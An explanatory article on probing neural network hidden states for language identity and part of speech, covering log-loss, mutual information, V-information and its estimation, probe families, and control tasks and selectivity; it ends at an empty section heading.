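# Probing hidden states for language identity and part of speech: what probe-based information measures can and cannot show

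## What is a probe, and what are language identity and part of speech?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher records the vectors of numbers that a trained model computes while processing text, then trains a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors. Two common targets are language identity (which language the text is in) and part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on). The model was trained to predict words or to translate, not to label these properties, and researchers use probes to test whether its vectors carry information about them anyway.

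### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of adjacent tokens into longer ones. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, called its input embedding, that is the same wherever the token occurs.

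The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Each transformer layer adds the outputs of two components to each token's vector. A feedforward network transforms each token's vector on its own, and attention, the only component that does so, brings in information from other tokens (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2024). A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 320 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long.

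The word "walk" has the same input embedding in "they walk" and "a long walk", but its hidden states differ because attention mixes in information from the neighbouring words. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the earlier words can contribute.

### The probing procedure

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, in a form that has hardly changed since. They trained a translation model and froze its parameters. They then ran labelled text through the model and collected a vector for every word at a chosen layer. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict each word's label from its vector, and scored it on held-out text.

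If the model weren't frozen, training the probe would also update the model and teach it the label. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without altering what they measure. The probe is tested on held-out text because it can memorise a good deal of its training data. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 17 possible labels, even the simplest probe has 69,649 parameters.

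That simplest probe is linear. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for one label, $b$ holds one constant per label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training has no bad local minima to get stuck in, since the problem is convex. The usual alternative is a small neural network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which puts at least one further layer of units between the hidden state and the label. An MLP can pick up combinations that a linear probe can't, such as "one of these two directions is active but not both". Belinkov and colleagues used an MLP with one hidden layer, and report that a linear classifier gave lower scores but similar trends. How large a probe ought to be is a matter of dispute.

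Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions in the hidden states before probing. The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most.

### The two labels

Labeling text by language takes almost no work, because corpora come sorted by language. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates grammar in the same way across languages, files each of its treebanks (collections of parsed sentences) under its language. The November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The next release has about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

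A language label taken from the corpus can coincide with other properties of the corpus, such as genre. The Afrikaans treebank consists of government documents, while one of the two Akkadian treebanks consists of royal inscriptions from the Neo-Assyrian empire, so a probe that separates the two might be picking up genre as much as language. The project also has treebanks with parallel sentences for some languages, which reduce this problem. The label is also crude for single tokens, since a numeral or a foreign name in a French text counts as French.

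Part-of-speech labels take substantial annotation work. The Universal Dependencies project uses 17 tags: noun, proper noun, verb, auxiliary, adjective, adverb, pronoun, determiner, adposition (prepositions and similar words), numeral, particle, coordinating conjunction, subordinating conjunction, interjection, punctuation, symbol, and X for anything else. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal Dependencies v2* that a language need not use all 17 tags but cannot add its own.

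Some tagging decisions are conventions. Annotators tag the Czech passive participle as an adjective because it resembles adjectives, although it also has verbal features. The tagged words also don't always match the model's tokens. Annotators treat French *au* as two words, *à* and *le*, each with its own tag, but a tokenizer may keep it as one token. It may also split a longer word into four. Researchers therefore have to choose which vector represents each word.

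A word's tag depends on how the sentence uses it, so "walk" is a verb in "they walk" and a noun in "a long walk". In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report that in two English corpora, labeled with a finer set of 45 tags, around 85% of distinct words only ever take one tag. The rest are common words that make up 55% to 67% of running text. "Back", for example, can take six different tags.

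A tagger that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag gets about 92% right on English newspaper text. The best taggers reach about 97%, which is roughly human accuracy. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline, since a probe that scores 92% on such text may have recovered nothing from the hidden state except which word it was.

### Log-loss, entropy and mutual information

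Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident a probe was, but log-loss does. The log-loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose a probe assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1 to the correct tags of three words. The losses are 1, 2 and 0 bits, and the average is 1 bit. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as about 10 bits when the correct tag has a probability of 1/1000.

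Entropy measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at a hidden state:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

In a toy corpus where half the words are nouns, a quarter are verbs and a quarter are adjectives, the part-of-speech entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. This is also the lowest average log-loss that a guesser who knows only the frequencies can achieve. The entropy would be about 4.1 bits for 17 equally common tags and exactly 1 bit for two equally common languages.

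Mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls once something else is known:

$$I(Z;H) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid H)$$

Suppose that in the toy corpus every noun follows an article and no verb or adjective does. Checking for an article then identifies the nouns, which are half the words, with certainty. Each remaining word is equally likely to be a verb or an adjective, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining entropy across all words is 0.5 bits, so the clue carries 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit about part of speech.

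When hidden states replace the article, nobody can compute the remaining entropy directly, because the states are long vectors of continuous numbers and Shannon's definition assumes an observer who can exploit any pattern in them. Researchers can compute a probe's log-loss instead, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. The estimate can only be too low, because no probe's expected loss can fall below the true remaining entropy. If a probe in the toy corpus averages 0.8 bits of loss, it has accounted for 0.7 bits, and the actual mutual information is at least that. This gap between the estimate and the true value led to V-information, a measure that includes the probe's limits in its definition.

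### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. Alain and Bengio independently proposed the same idea for image models in 2016, and translation models were the next major focus.

Belinkov and colleagues probed translation systems built from small recurrent networks, an architecture that transformers have since displaced. On Arabic, probes predicted the correct part-of-speech tag for 80% of words when the system read whole words and for 94% when it built words from characters, which makes sense for a language that marks the definite article with a prefix. Probes did better on the first layer than on the second in every comparison, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. So the layer where probes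 best predict part of speech need not be the one that most helps the model with its own task.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, report from a comparison by Liu and colleagues that the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, gave no major gain in part-of-speech accuracy over those of a recurrent model. The simple baseline already comes close to the ceiling, so there was little room for improvement. Linear probes were still in use in 2025, when *LPASS*, a paper on finding vulnerabilities in program code, described placing them after each layer of a large language model.

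In 2021, after doubts about probing had accumulated, Belinkov wrote a critical review that lists five weaknesses. First, a score such as 87.8% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights. Second, the result depends on the classifier, since a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Third, probing finds correlations and does not establish that the model relies on what the probe found. Fourth, a finite dataset represents the task imperfectly. Fifth, a probe can only look for a property that somebody has already defined and annotated, which has mostly meant English and a handful of grammatical categories.

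### Present, decodable, used

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating three different claims as one. For the hidden state of "walk" in "a long walk" at a middle layer, the claims are that the vector contains information about the word's part of speech, that a given kind of probe can decode that information, and that the model uses it to produce its output.

Presence, the weakest of the three, is a matter of mutual information. The data processing inequality shows that processing an input cannot add information about a label. The raw text of a sentence therefore contains at least as much information about part of speech as any layer computed from it. This applies to the layer as a whole. A single token's vector can gain information because attention brings it in from neighbouring tokens.

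Decodability can rise while Shannon information stays the same or falls. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. They also measured the rise in decodability in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the error of linear probes fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks. Layer size can't explain the drop, because all six had the same number of channels, though the probes used a pooled summary of each layer rather than the whole layer.

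Belinkov and colleagues trained a system only to copy Arabic text. It reproduced test sentences almost perfectly, so its vectors together must have kept nearly all the information about the words. Yet those vectors were worse for predicting part of speech than the vectors of systems trained to translate.

A claim that a property is decodable is incomplete without the kind of probe used, because "linearly decodable" and "decodable by an MLP with one hidden layer" are different findings. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since a stronger probe might succeed.

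To say that a model uses a piece of information is to make a causal claim. If the model uses the fact that "walk" is a noun here, then changing that fact in the hidden state, and as little else as possible, should change what the model predicts next. A probe's score can't show whether this happens, because the probe is a separate classifier trained afterwards and is not part of the model. The information it decodes may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Later layers may also rely on a feature in a form that a linear probe misses, because they are not linear classifiers themselves.

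## How does V-information turn a probe's errors into bits?

V-information measures how much a hidden state helps a chosen family of probes predict a label. It is the drop, in bits, in the lowest log-loss those probes can reach once they receive the hidden state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* and call it a "variational extension" of Shannon's theory. A variational method replaces a quantity that is too hard to compute with the best value found by searching a manageable family of functions. Researchers already do this when they use a probe's loss to estimate mutual information, and they treat the gap between the estimate and the true value as error. Xu and colleagues instead define information as the best value within the family, so a pattern that linear probes can't read doesn't count as information for linear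 probes.

### The definition

An observer predicts a label $Y$ either with side information $X$ or without any. Xu and colleagues write the absence of side information as $\varnothing$. In probing, $X$ is the hidden state and $Y$ is the language or part of speech.

The predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of functions the observer may use. Each function $f$ takes either a hidden state or $\varnothing$ and returns a probability for every possible label. We write $f[x](y)$ for the probability of label $y$ when the input is $x$. The family could be all linear probes with a softmax output, or all MLPs with a single hidden layer of 100 units, but it does not include the language model itself.

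The family $\mathcal{V}$ must satisfy one condition, called optional ignorance. If some function in $\mathcal{V}$ outputs the distribution $P$ for some input, $\mathcal{V}$ must also contain a function that outputs $P$ for every input, including $\varnothing$. The observer can therefore always ignore the hidden state. A linear probe ignores it when the weight matrix is zero and the constants alone produce $P$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that both linear models and feedforward networks meet the condition.

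This requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose a linear probe has no constant term and receives a vector of zeros to represent $\varnothing$. On a binary label it can then only predict 50/50, for a loss of 1 bit. Now suppose the labels are split 80/20 and the hidden states are independent of them, but one coordinate is always 1. Given the hidden states, the probe can use that coordinate as its missing constant, predict 80/20 and reduce the loss to 0.72 bits. It would then seem that these independent hidden states carry 0.28 bits of information about the label.

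With a valid family, the two entropies are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

and V-information is the difference between them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

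$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population of tokens, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that functions in the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. For a linear probe with constants, the first entropy is the Shannon entropy of the label, because the constants can match any label frequencies, so only the second entropy depends on how good the probes are.

For such families, V-information can't exceed mutual information, because no probe's expected loss falls below the true remaining entropy. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) proves this by writing the expected loss as the sum of the remaining entropy and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct label probabilities and the probe's. This divergence measures mismatch and is never negative.

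### Properties and special cases

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets an observer who has the hidden state ignore it and make the best prediction available without it. It is zero when the hidden state and the label are independent. Accuracy has no such fixed baseline, because a probe's accuracy on an uninformative hidden state equals the share of the most common label, which might be 50% in one corpus and 80% in another.

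Enlarging the family never raises either entropy. So if both families can match the label frequencies, the larger one gives at least as much V-information.

Zero V-information for one family also doesn't imply zero for another. Xu and colleagues tested this on methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an adversary that tries to predict it. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against the class of adversary used in training, but other classes of neural network could still extract the attribute.

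Mutual information is symmetric, so $X$ gives as many bits about $Y$ as $Y$ gives about $X$. V-information depends on the direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no publicly known efficient method for recovering them from their product. For an observer limited to efficient computation, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

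If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a much smaller family, it equals the variance of the label multiplied by $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose the label $Y$ is a number and each prediction is a bell curve with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of the hidden state. The log-loss in nats (units based on natural logarithms) is then the squared error plus a constant. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is centred on the mean of $Y$, so the average squared error is the variance of $Y$. Using the hidden state reduces this to the residual variance of the regression. V-information is the difference between the two average losses, in which the constants cancel, leaving $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$.

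The $R^2$ case also shows that these scores depend on the data distribution. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers on a statistical task for which the best achievable $R^2$ can be computed exactly. On a new data distribution, the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from the model's entire input fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Garg then measured each probe score on the range from the $R^2$ that a simple part of the input already gives to the highest achievable $R^2$. The probe recovered 78% of that range before the shift and 82% after it, so its lower raw score didn't mean that the hidden states had become less informative. V-information can change in the same way, so a difference in bits between two corpora may come from the corpora.

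### Why a later layer can score higher

Xu and colleagues introduce the idea with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are close to useless. If $t$ is the decryption algorithm and $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of language-processing functions, then

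$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0$$

So processing can create usable information. Some sources describe this as violating the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) says it does not, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality remains true for mutual information, but V-information doesn't obey the corresponding rule.

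A layer of a language model can make information usable by a linear probe, much as decryption makes a message readable. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and a word is a noun exactly when they differ. The hidden state has 1 bit of mutual information with the label "noun or not", but a linear probe gets none of it because its best prediction is always 50/50. Suppose the next layer's feedforward network then adds a third coordinate that is 1 only when the first two are both 1. The sum of the first two minus twice the third equals 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else. A linear probe on the new layer can therefore get the full bit, even though everything the layer added could be computed from the old one.

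In a real transformer, attention is a second possible cause of a rise in V-information from one layer to the next, since it can add Shannon information to a single token's hidden state. The rise alone doesn't show which of the two happened. V-information can also fall if a layer discards information or rearranges it into a form the probes can't decode.

Xu and colleagues showed the difference between the two measures on short videos of moving digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to work out their order. Using V-information, with an image-predicting neural network as the family, they could still recover the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

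Hewitt and colleagues argue that mutual information was never the goal of probing, although an earlier paper by Pimentel and colleagues had treated probing as a way to estimate it. No layer can hold more Shannon information about a label than the sentence itself, and on Hewitt and colleagues' reading, Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues accept the premise, but point out that a code assigning every distinct sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, and nobody would find the integers equally useful. Their conclusion seems better, though it makes every result depend on the choice of probe family, which the theory doesn't specify.

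### Estimating it from data

Nobody can compute the two entropies exactly, since that would require averaging over all possible text and finding the best predictor in the family. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates them using only two trained models. Applied to probes, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the probe family and collect labelled hidden states from one layer, as in any probing study.
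2. Split the examples into training, validation and held-out sets drawn from the same distribution.
3. Train a probe on the training set to minimise log-loss, and stop when the loss on the validation set stops falling.
4. Train a second probe from the same family on the same labels, with the null input in place of every hidden state. For a linear probe with constants, this amounts to counting how often each label occurs.
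5. Compute the average log-loss of each probe on the held-out set, and subtract the first probe's loss from the second's.

*DispaRisk* (2024), a method for auditing datasets for unfairness, uses the same three-way split. The validation set matters because a researcher who chooses the probe with the lowest held-out loss from many will tend to choose one whose loss is low partly by chance.

Most software reports log-loss in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text in ten languages, so the label entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the probe's held-out loss is 0.35 nats, or 0.50 bits, the estimated V-information is 3.32 − 0.50 = 2.82 bits. By this estimate, the probe family can extract about 85% of the label entropy from the hidden states. Without the conversion, the estimate would be 2.97 bits, which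 is too high.

The same calculation works for a single example. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information as

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

where $g'$ is the probe trained on hidden states and $g$ is the one trained on the null input. In the ten-language corpus, $g$ gives every language a probability of 0.1. If $g'$ gives a French token a probability of 0.8 of being French, the token scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it gives 0.05, the token scores −1 bit, meaning that the probe would have done better to ignore the hidden state. The average over the held-out set is the V-information estimate.

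Researchers can also average these scores over part of the data, for example to compare French tokens with Finnish ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against calling the average over French tokens the V-information of French. In a corpus containing only French, every token has the same language label, so the V-information about language identity would be zero.

### Two probes with the same accuracy

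Two probes with the same accuracy can have very different log-losses, and therefore give very different estimates of V-information. Suppose a binary label is balanced, so its entropy is 1 bit, and both probes pick the right label for 90% of held-out examples. The first always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 bits on each correct answer and 3.32 bits on each mistake, which averages 0.47 bits. Subtracting this average from the entropy gives an estimate of 0.53 bits. The second always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.999. Its loss is almost zero when it is right but nearly 10 bits when it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.998 bits and the estimate is close to zero.

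| Probability given to the chosen label | Average loss (bits) | Estimated V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

All five rows describe probes that are 90% accurate. The estimate is highest where the stated confidence matches the accuracy.

If the probes are linear, these differences don't come from the hidden states. Multiplying every weight and constant in the 0.999 probe by about 0.32 turns it into the 0.9 probe. Both probes belong to the same family, so the family's V-information is at least 0.53 bits whichever one training produces. The near-zero estimate is too low because the 0.999 probe is overconfident.

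Overconfidence of this kind is common when a model trains for too long. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The V-information estimates were similar across the models for the first three passes, then diverged and declined. By the tenth pass every model's estimate was at its lowest, although accuracy on the test set had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of the correct label long before they started choosing the wrong one. This experiment trained whole language models, but a small probe with tens of thousands of weights can overfit in the same way. An estimate in bits is therefore hard to trust unless the researcher also reports how training was stopped, or at least the accuracy.

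### Which way the estimate errs

Estimates of V-information based on held-out loss are too low on average. The definition uses the best function in the family, but the researcher has only the one that training produced. That function's expected loss on new text can equal the best function's but can't be lower. Zhang and colleagues note that training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

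The null probe's own error pushes the estimate up. This error is usually tiny, because a null probe for 17 part-of-speech tags has only 16 free parameters, while a linear probe on the hidden states has tens of thousands. The error disappears when the corpus is balanced by design and the label entropy is known.

V-information can't be negative, but an estimate of it is negative whenever the trained probe does worse on held-out text than the label frequencies alone, as in the last row of the table. The estimate also varies by chance because the held-out set is finite. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1 bit, then 10,000 independent examples give a standard error of 0.01 bits. Tokens from the same sentence aren't independent, so the real error would be larger. Zhang and colleagues allow for sampling error with a tolerance of 0.01 bits when they test whether a dataset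 contains any usable information about its labels.

Training loss is biased in the opposite direction. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that ordinary conditional entropy computed from a finite sample is too low on average, which makes the information look too high. The same reasoning applies to probes. The probe that fits a sample best has a loss on that sample no higher than the loss of the best probe for the population, so the training loss is on average at or below the true V-entropy. In an extreme case, a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional hidden states can usually fit any labels for 4,000 examples. Even if the labels were random, its training loss would approach zero and the hidden states would seem to contain the whole label entropy.

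If training finds the best fit to the sample, the true V-entropy lies, on average, between the training loss and the held-out loss. A large gap between the two losses is a sign of too little data.

### What the error bound guarantees

Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the estimation error. Suppose the natural logarithm of every probability that the family can output lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then the chance is at most $2\delta$ that an estimate from $N$ examples misses the true V-information, in either direction, by more than

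$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

nats.

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}})$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. It measures how closely the log-probabilities of some function in the family can match random signs, assigned to each example by a coin flip. A more flexible family can match more patterns of signs, so its complexity is higher. The second term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

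Mutual information is harder to estimate directly. Xu and colleagues cite one popular estimator that can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and another whose variance grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that any method that guarantees a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information for every possible distribution faces severe statistical limits. Estimating a cross-entropy loss doesn't have this problem, and its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ even when the loss is large.

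The theorem is less useful as an error bar for a particular probe. It covers estimates that use the same sample for fitting and scoring, whereas researchers usually score the probe on held-out text. It also assumes a limit on how extreme the probabilities can be, and an ordinary softmax probe has no such limit unless the researcher restricts its weights.

The bound is also numerically loose. Suppose the family never outputs a probability below about 0.00005, which makes $B$ equal to 10, and the researcher wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.54 nats, or 0.78 bits. In the ten-language example, an estimate of 2.82 bits would then show only that the true value is above 2 bits, even before accounting for the complexity of the family. A million examples would reduce the second term to 0.08 bits. In practice, the theorem is mostly useful for showing that simpler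 families and larger samples give more reliable estimates.

### How much data a probe needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *On the data requirements of probing* that probing studies have used datasets of anywhere from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They propose a way to choose the size for comparing two set-ups, such as two layers or two kinds of probe. The researcher runs both on a small pilot dataset, halves the difference between their scores, and uses a bound from learning theory to find how many training examples would keep the error below that value. If the pilot difference is very small, around half a percentage point, there may be no real difference for a larger dataset to reveal.

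Zhu and colleagues tried this on sentence-classification tasks, such as telling past tense from present. The recommended sizes always gave a statistical power above 0.8, meaning a more than 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Zhu and colleagues make a mistake in their worked example. They treat a probe with 4,097 weights, each stored in 32 bits, as one of 2³² × 4,097 possible classifiers, and conclude that 65,536 training examples keep accuracy within 0.039 of the best achievable. But the weights can vary independently, so the number of possible classifiers is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097. With that count, the same formula gives a margin of about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can only range from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples instead of the 40,000 they calculate.

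Probes work with far fewer than 73 million examples. The bound has to hold for the worst possible data, and hidden states are much easier to learn from. The evidence for the procedure is that it worked on the tasks tested, and the bound adds little to that. A more direct check is to train the probe on growing fractions of the data and plot the held-out loss. If the loss is still falling when the probe trains on all the data, the estimate in bits is too low and would rise with more text.

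### Two uses from 2026

V-information is also used outside the study of hidden states. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used it to ask whether online shop listings have become easier for AI systems to act on. They took more than six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. They balanced the two decisions, so the text could contain at most 1 bit of V-information about them. Listings from before ChatGPT's release contained 0.645 bits, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the remaining 0.355 bits.

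Having the language model rewrite old listings raised the figure by only 0.018 bits, so a general drift towards AI-written prose doesn't explain the increase. A human study found no clear change in how much participants learned from the listings. The data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that ChatGPT caused the increase. They also acknowledge that the method assumes fine-tuning has found the best predictor in the family.

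*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the measure to determine when two models represent their inputs in the same way. It counts two representations as equivalent for a task if neither gives a chosen predictive family any usable information about the labels beyond what the other provides. The test has to run in both directions because one representation may contain all the useful information in the other, but not vice versa. The result also depends on the family, since two representations that differ for a restricted family can be equivalent for a more expressive one.

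## Which probe should be used, and how much does the answer change with it?

Depending on the probe, a hidden state can seem to carry all the information about a label or none. The clearest case is the earlier example, where a word is a noun exactly when two coordinates differ. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the coordinates, which together carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

No straight line separates the nouns from the other words, a result that *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits to Minsky and Papert. A linear probe can still be right 75% of the time by predicting "noun" whenever at least one coordinate is 1. Yet the V-information for linear probes is exactly zero. If $s(x_1, x_2)$ is the score that a linear probe gives to "noun", then whatever its weights,

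$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

Correct classification requires low scores on the left and high scores on the right, but both pairs have the same average, $m$. Because log-loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss can't be lower than it would be if all four scores equalled $m$. Equal scores give every word the same probability of being a noun, and the average loss is then lowest at a probability of 50%, where it is 1 bit. The probe with 75% accuracy does no better, because its one mistake, on (1,1), is also its most confident prediction of "noun".

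An MLP with two hidden units gets the full bit. The units compute $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, and the combination

$$\max(0, x_1+x_2) - 2\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$$

is 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else. By scaling this up, the output layer can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes.

In another layer, a single coordinate agrees with the label 90% of the time, and both linear probes and MLPs extract 0.53 bits. Linear probes rank this layer above the XOR layer, where they extract 0 bits, while MLPs rank it below, since they extract 1 bit from the XOR layer, and both rankings are correct.

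Linear probes often do better than this on hidden states from real models. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that linear probes can commonly read the XOR of two features. That causes a different problem, because a noun probe trained only on English text could learn either "noun" or "noun XOR French". The two labels are identical on English text but opposite on French text. In the paper's toy network, reading the XOR required much larger weights than reading the plain feature, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would probably learn "noun".

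### Probes that are bad at memorising

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue for probes that do well on the linguistic task and badly at memorising. They worry that a flexible probe can learn part of speech on its own if the hidden state identifies the word, because it can then memorise each word's usual tag.

They built control tasks to measure this. For part of speech, they took an English corpus with 45 tags and drew one tag at random for every distinct word, with common tags more likely to be drawn. Every occurrence of the word has that tag in both training and testing, so "walk" might be a determiner in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word and recall its tag, and it can only guess for words missing from the training set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy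 on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with two layers above its embedding layer. These are the results for the lower of the two:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
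| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on part of speech and by 21.6 points on the control task, which is to memorise random tags. Its small advantage on part of speech may therefore come from its capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on part of speech but lowers it by 12 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't make the MLP more selective. With a dropout rate of 0.4, selectivity was 4.1.

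The two probes also made different errors. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". The linear probe was better on names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the MLP tended to mislabel "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up separately that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, and combined the two itself.

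In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag each word had in training and assigns the most common tag to new words. But knowing a language also takes a lot of memorization, since nobody can work out from general principles that "the" is a determiner. They also point out that a control task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. Because the MLP was the more accurate probe overall, they take its "Systems" errors as a reason to use a better probe.

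Selectivity values can also be hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure, at every stage of training and in both models tested. These properties depend mostly on context, so random tags fixed to words are easier to decode than the true labels. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training. For part of speech, the selectivity curve was close to a shifted copy of the accuracy curve, so subtracting the control added little information about the trend.

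Control tasks are still common. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses them at each layer of modern language models. It treats lower selectivity for MLPs than for linear probes as a sign that the MLPs' extra capacity captures spurious correlations.

Controls are most convincing when they target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the positional pattern but removes any other link between states and labels. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All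 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Does a control task measure only the probe?

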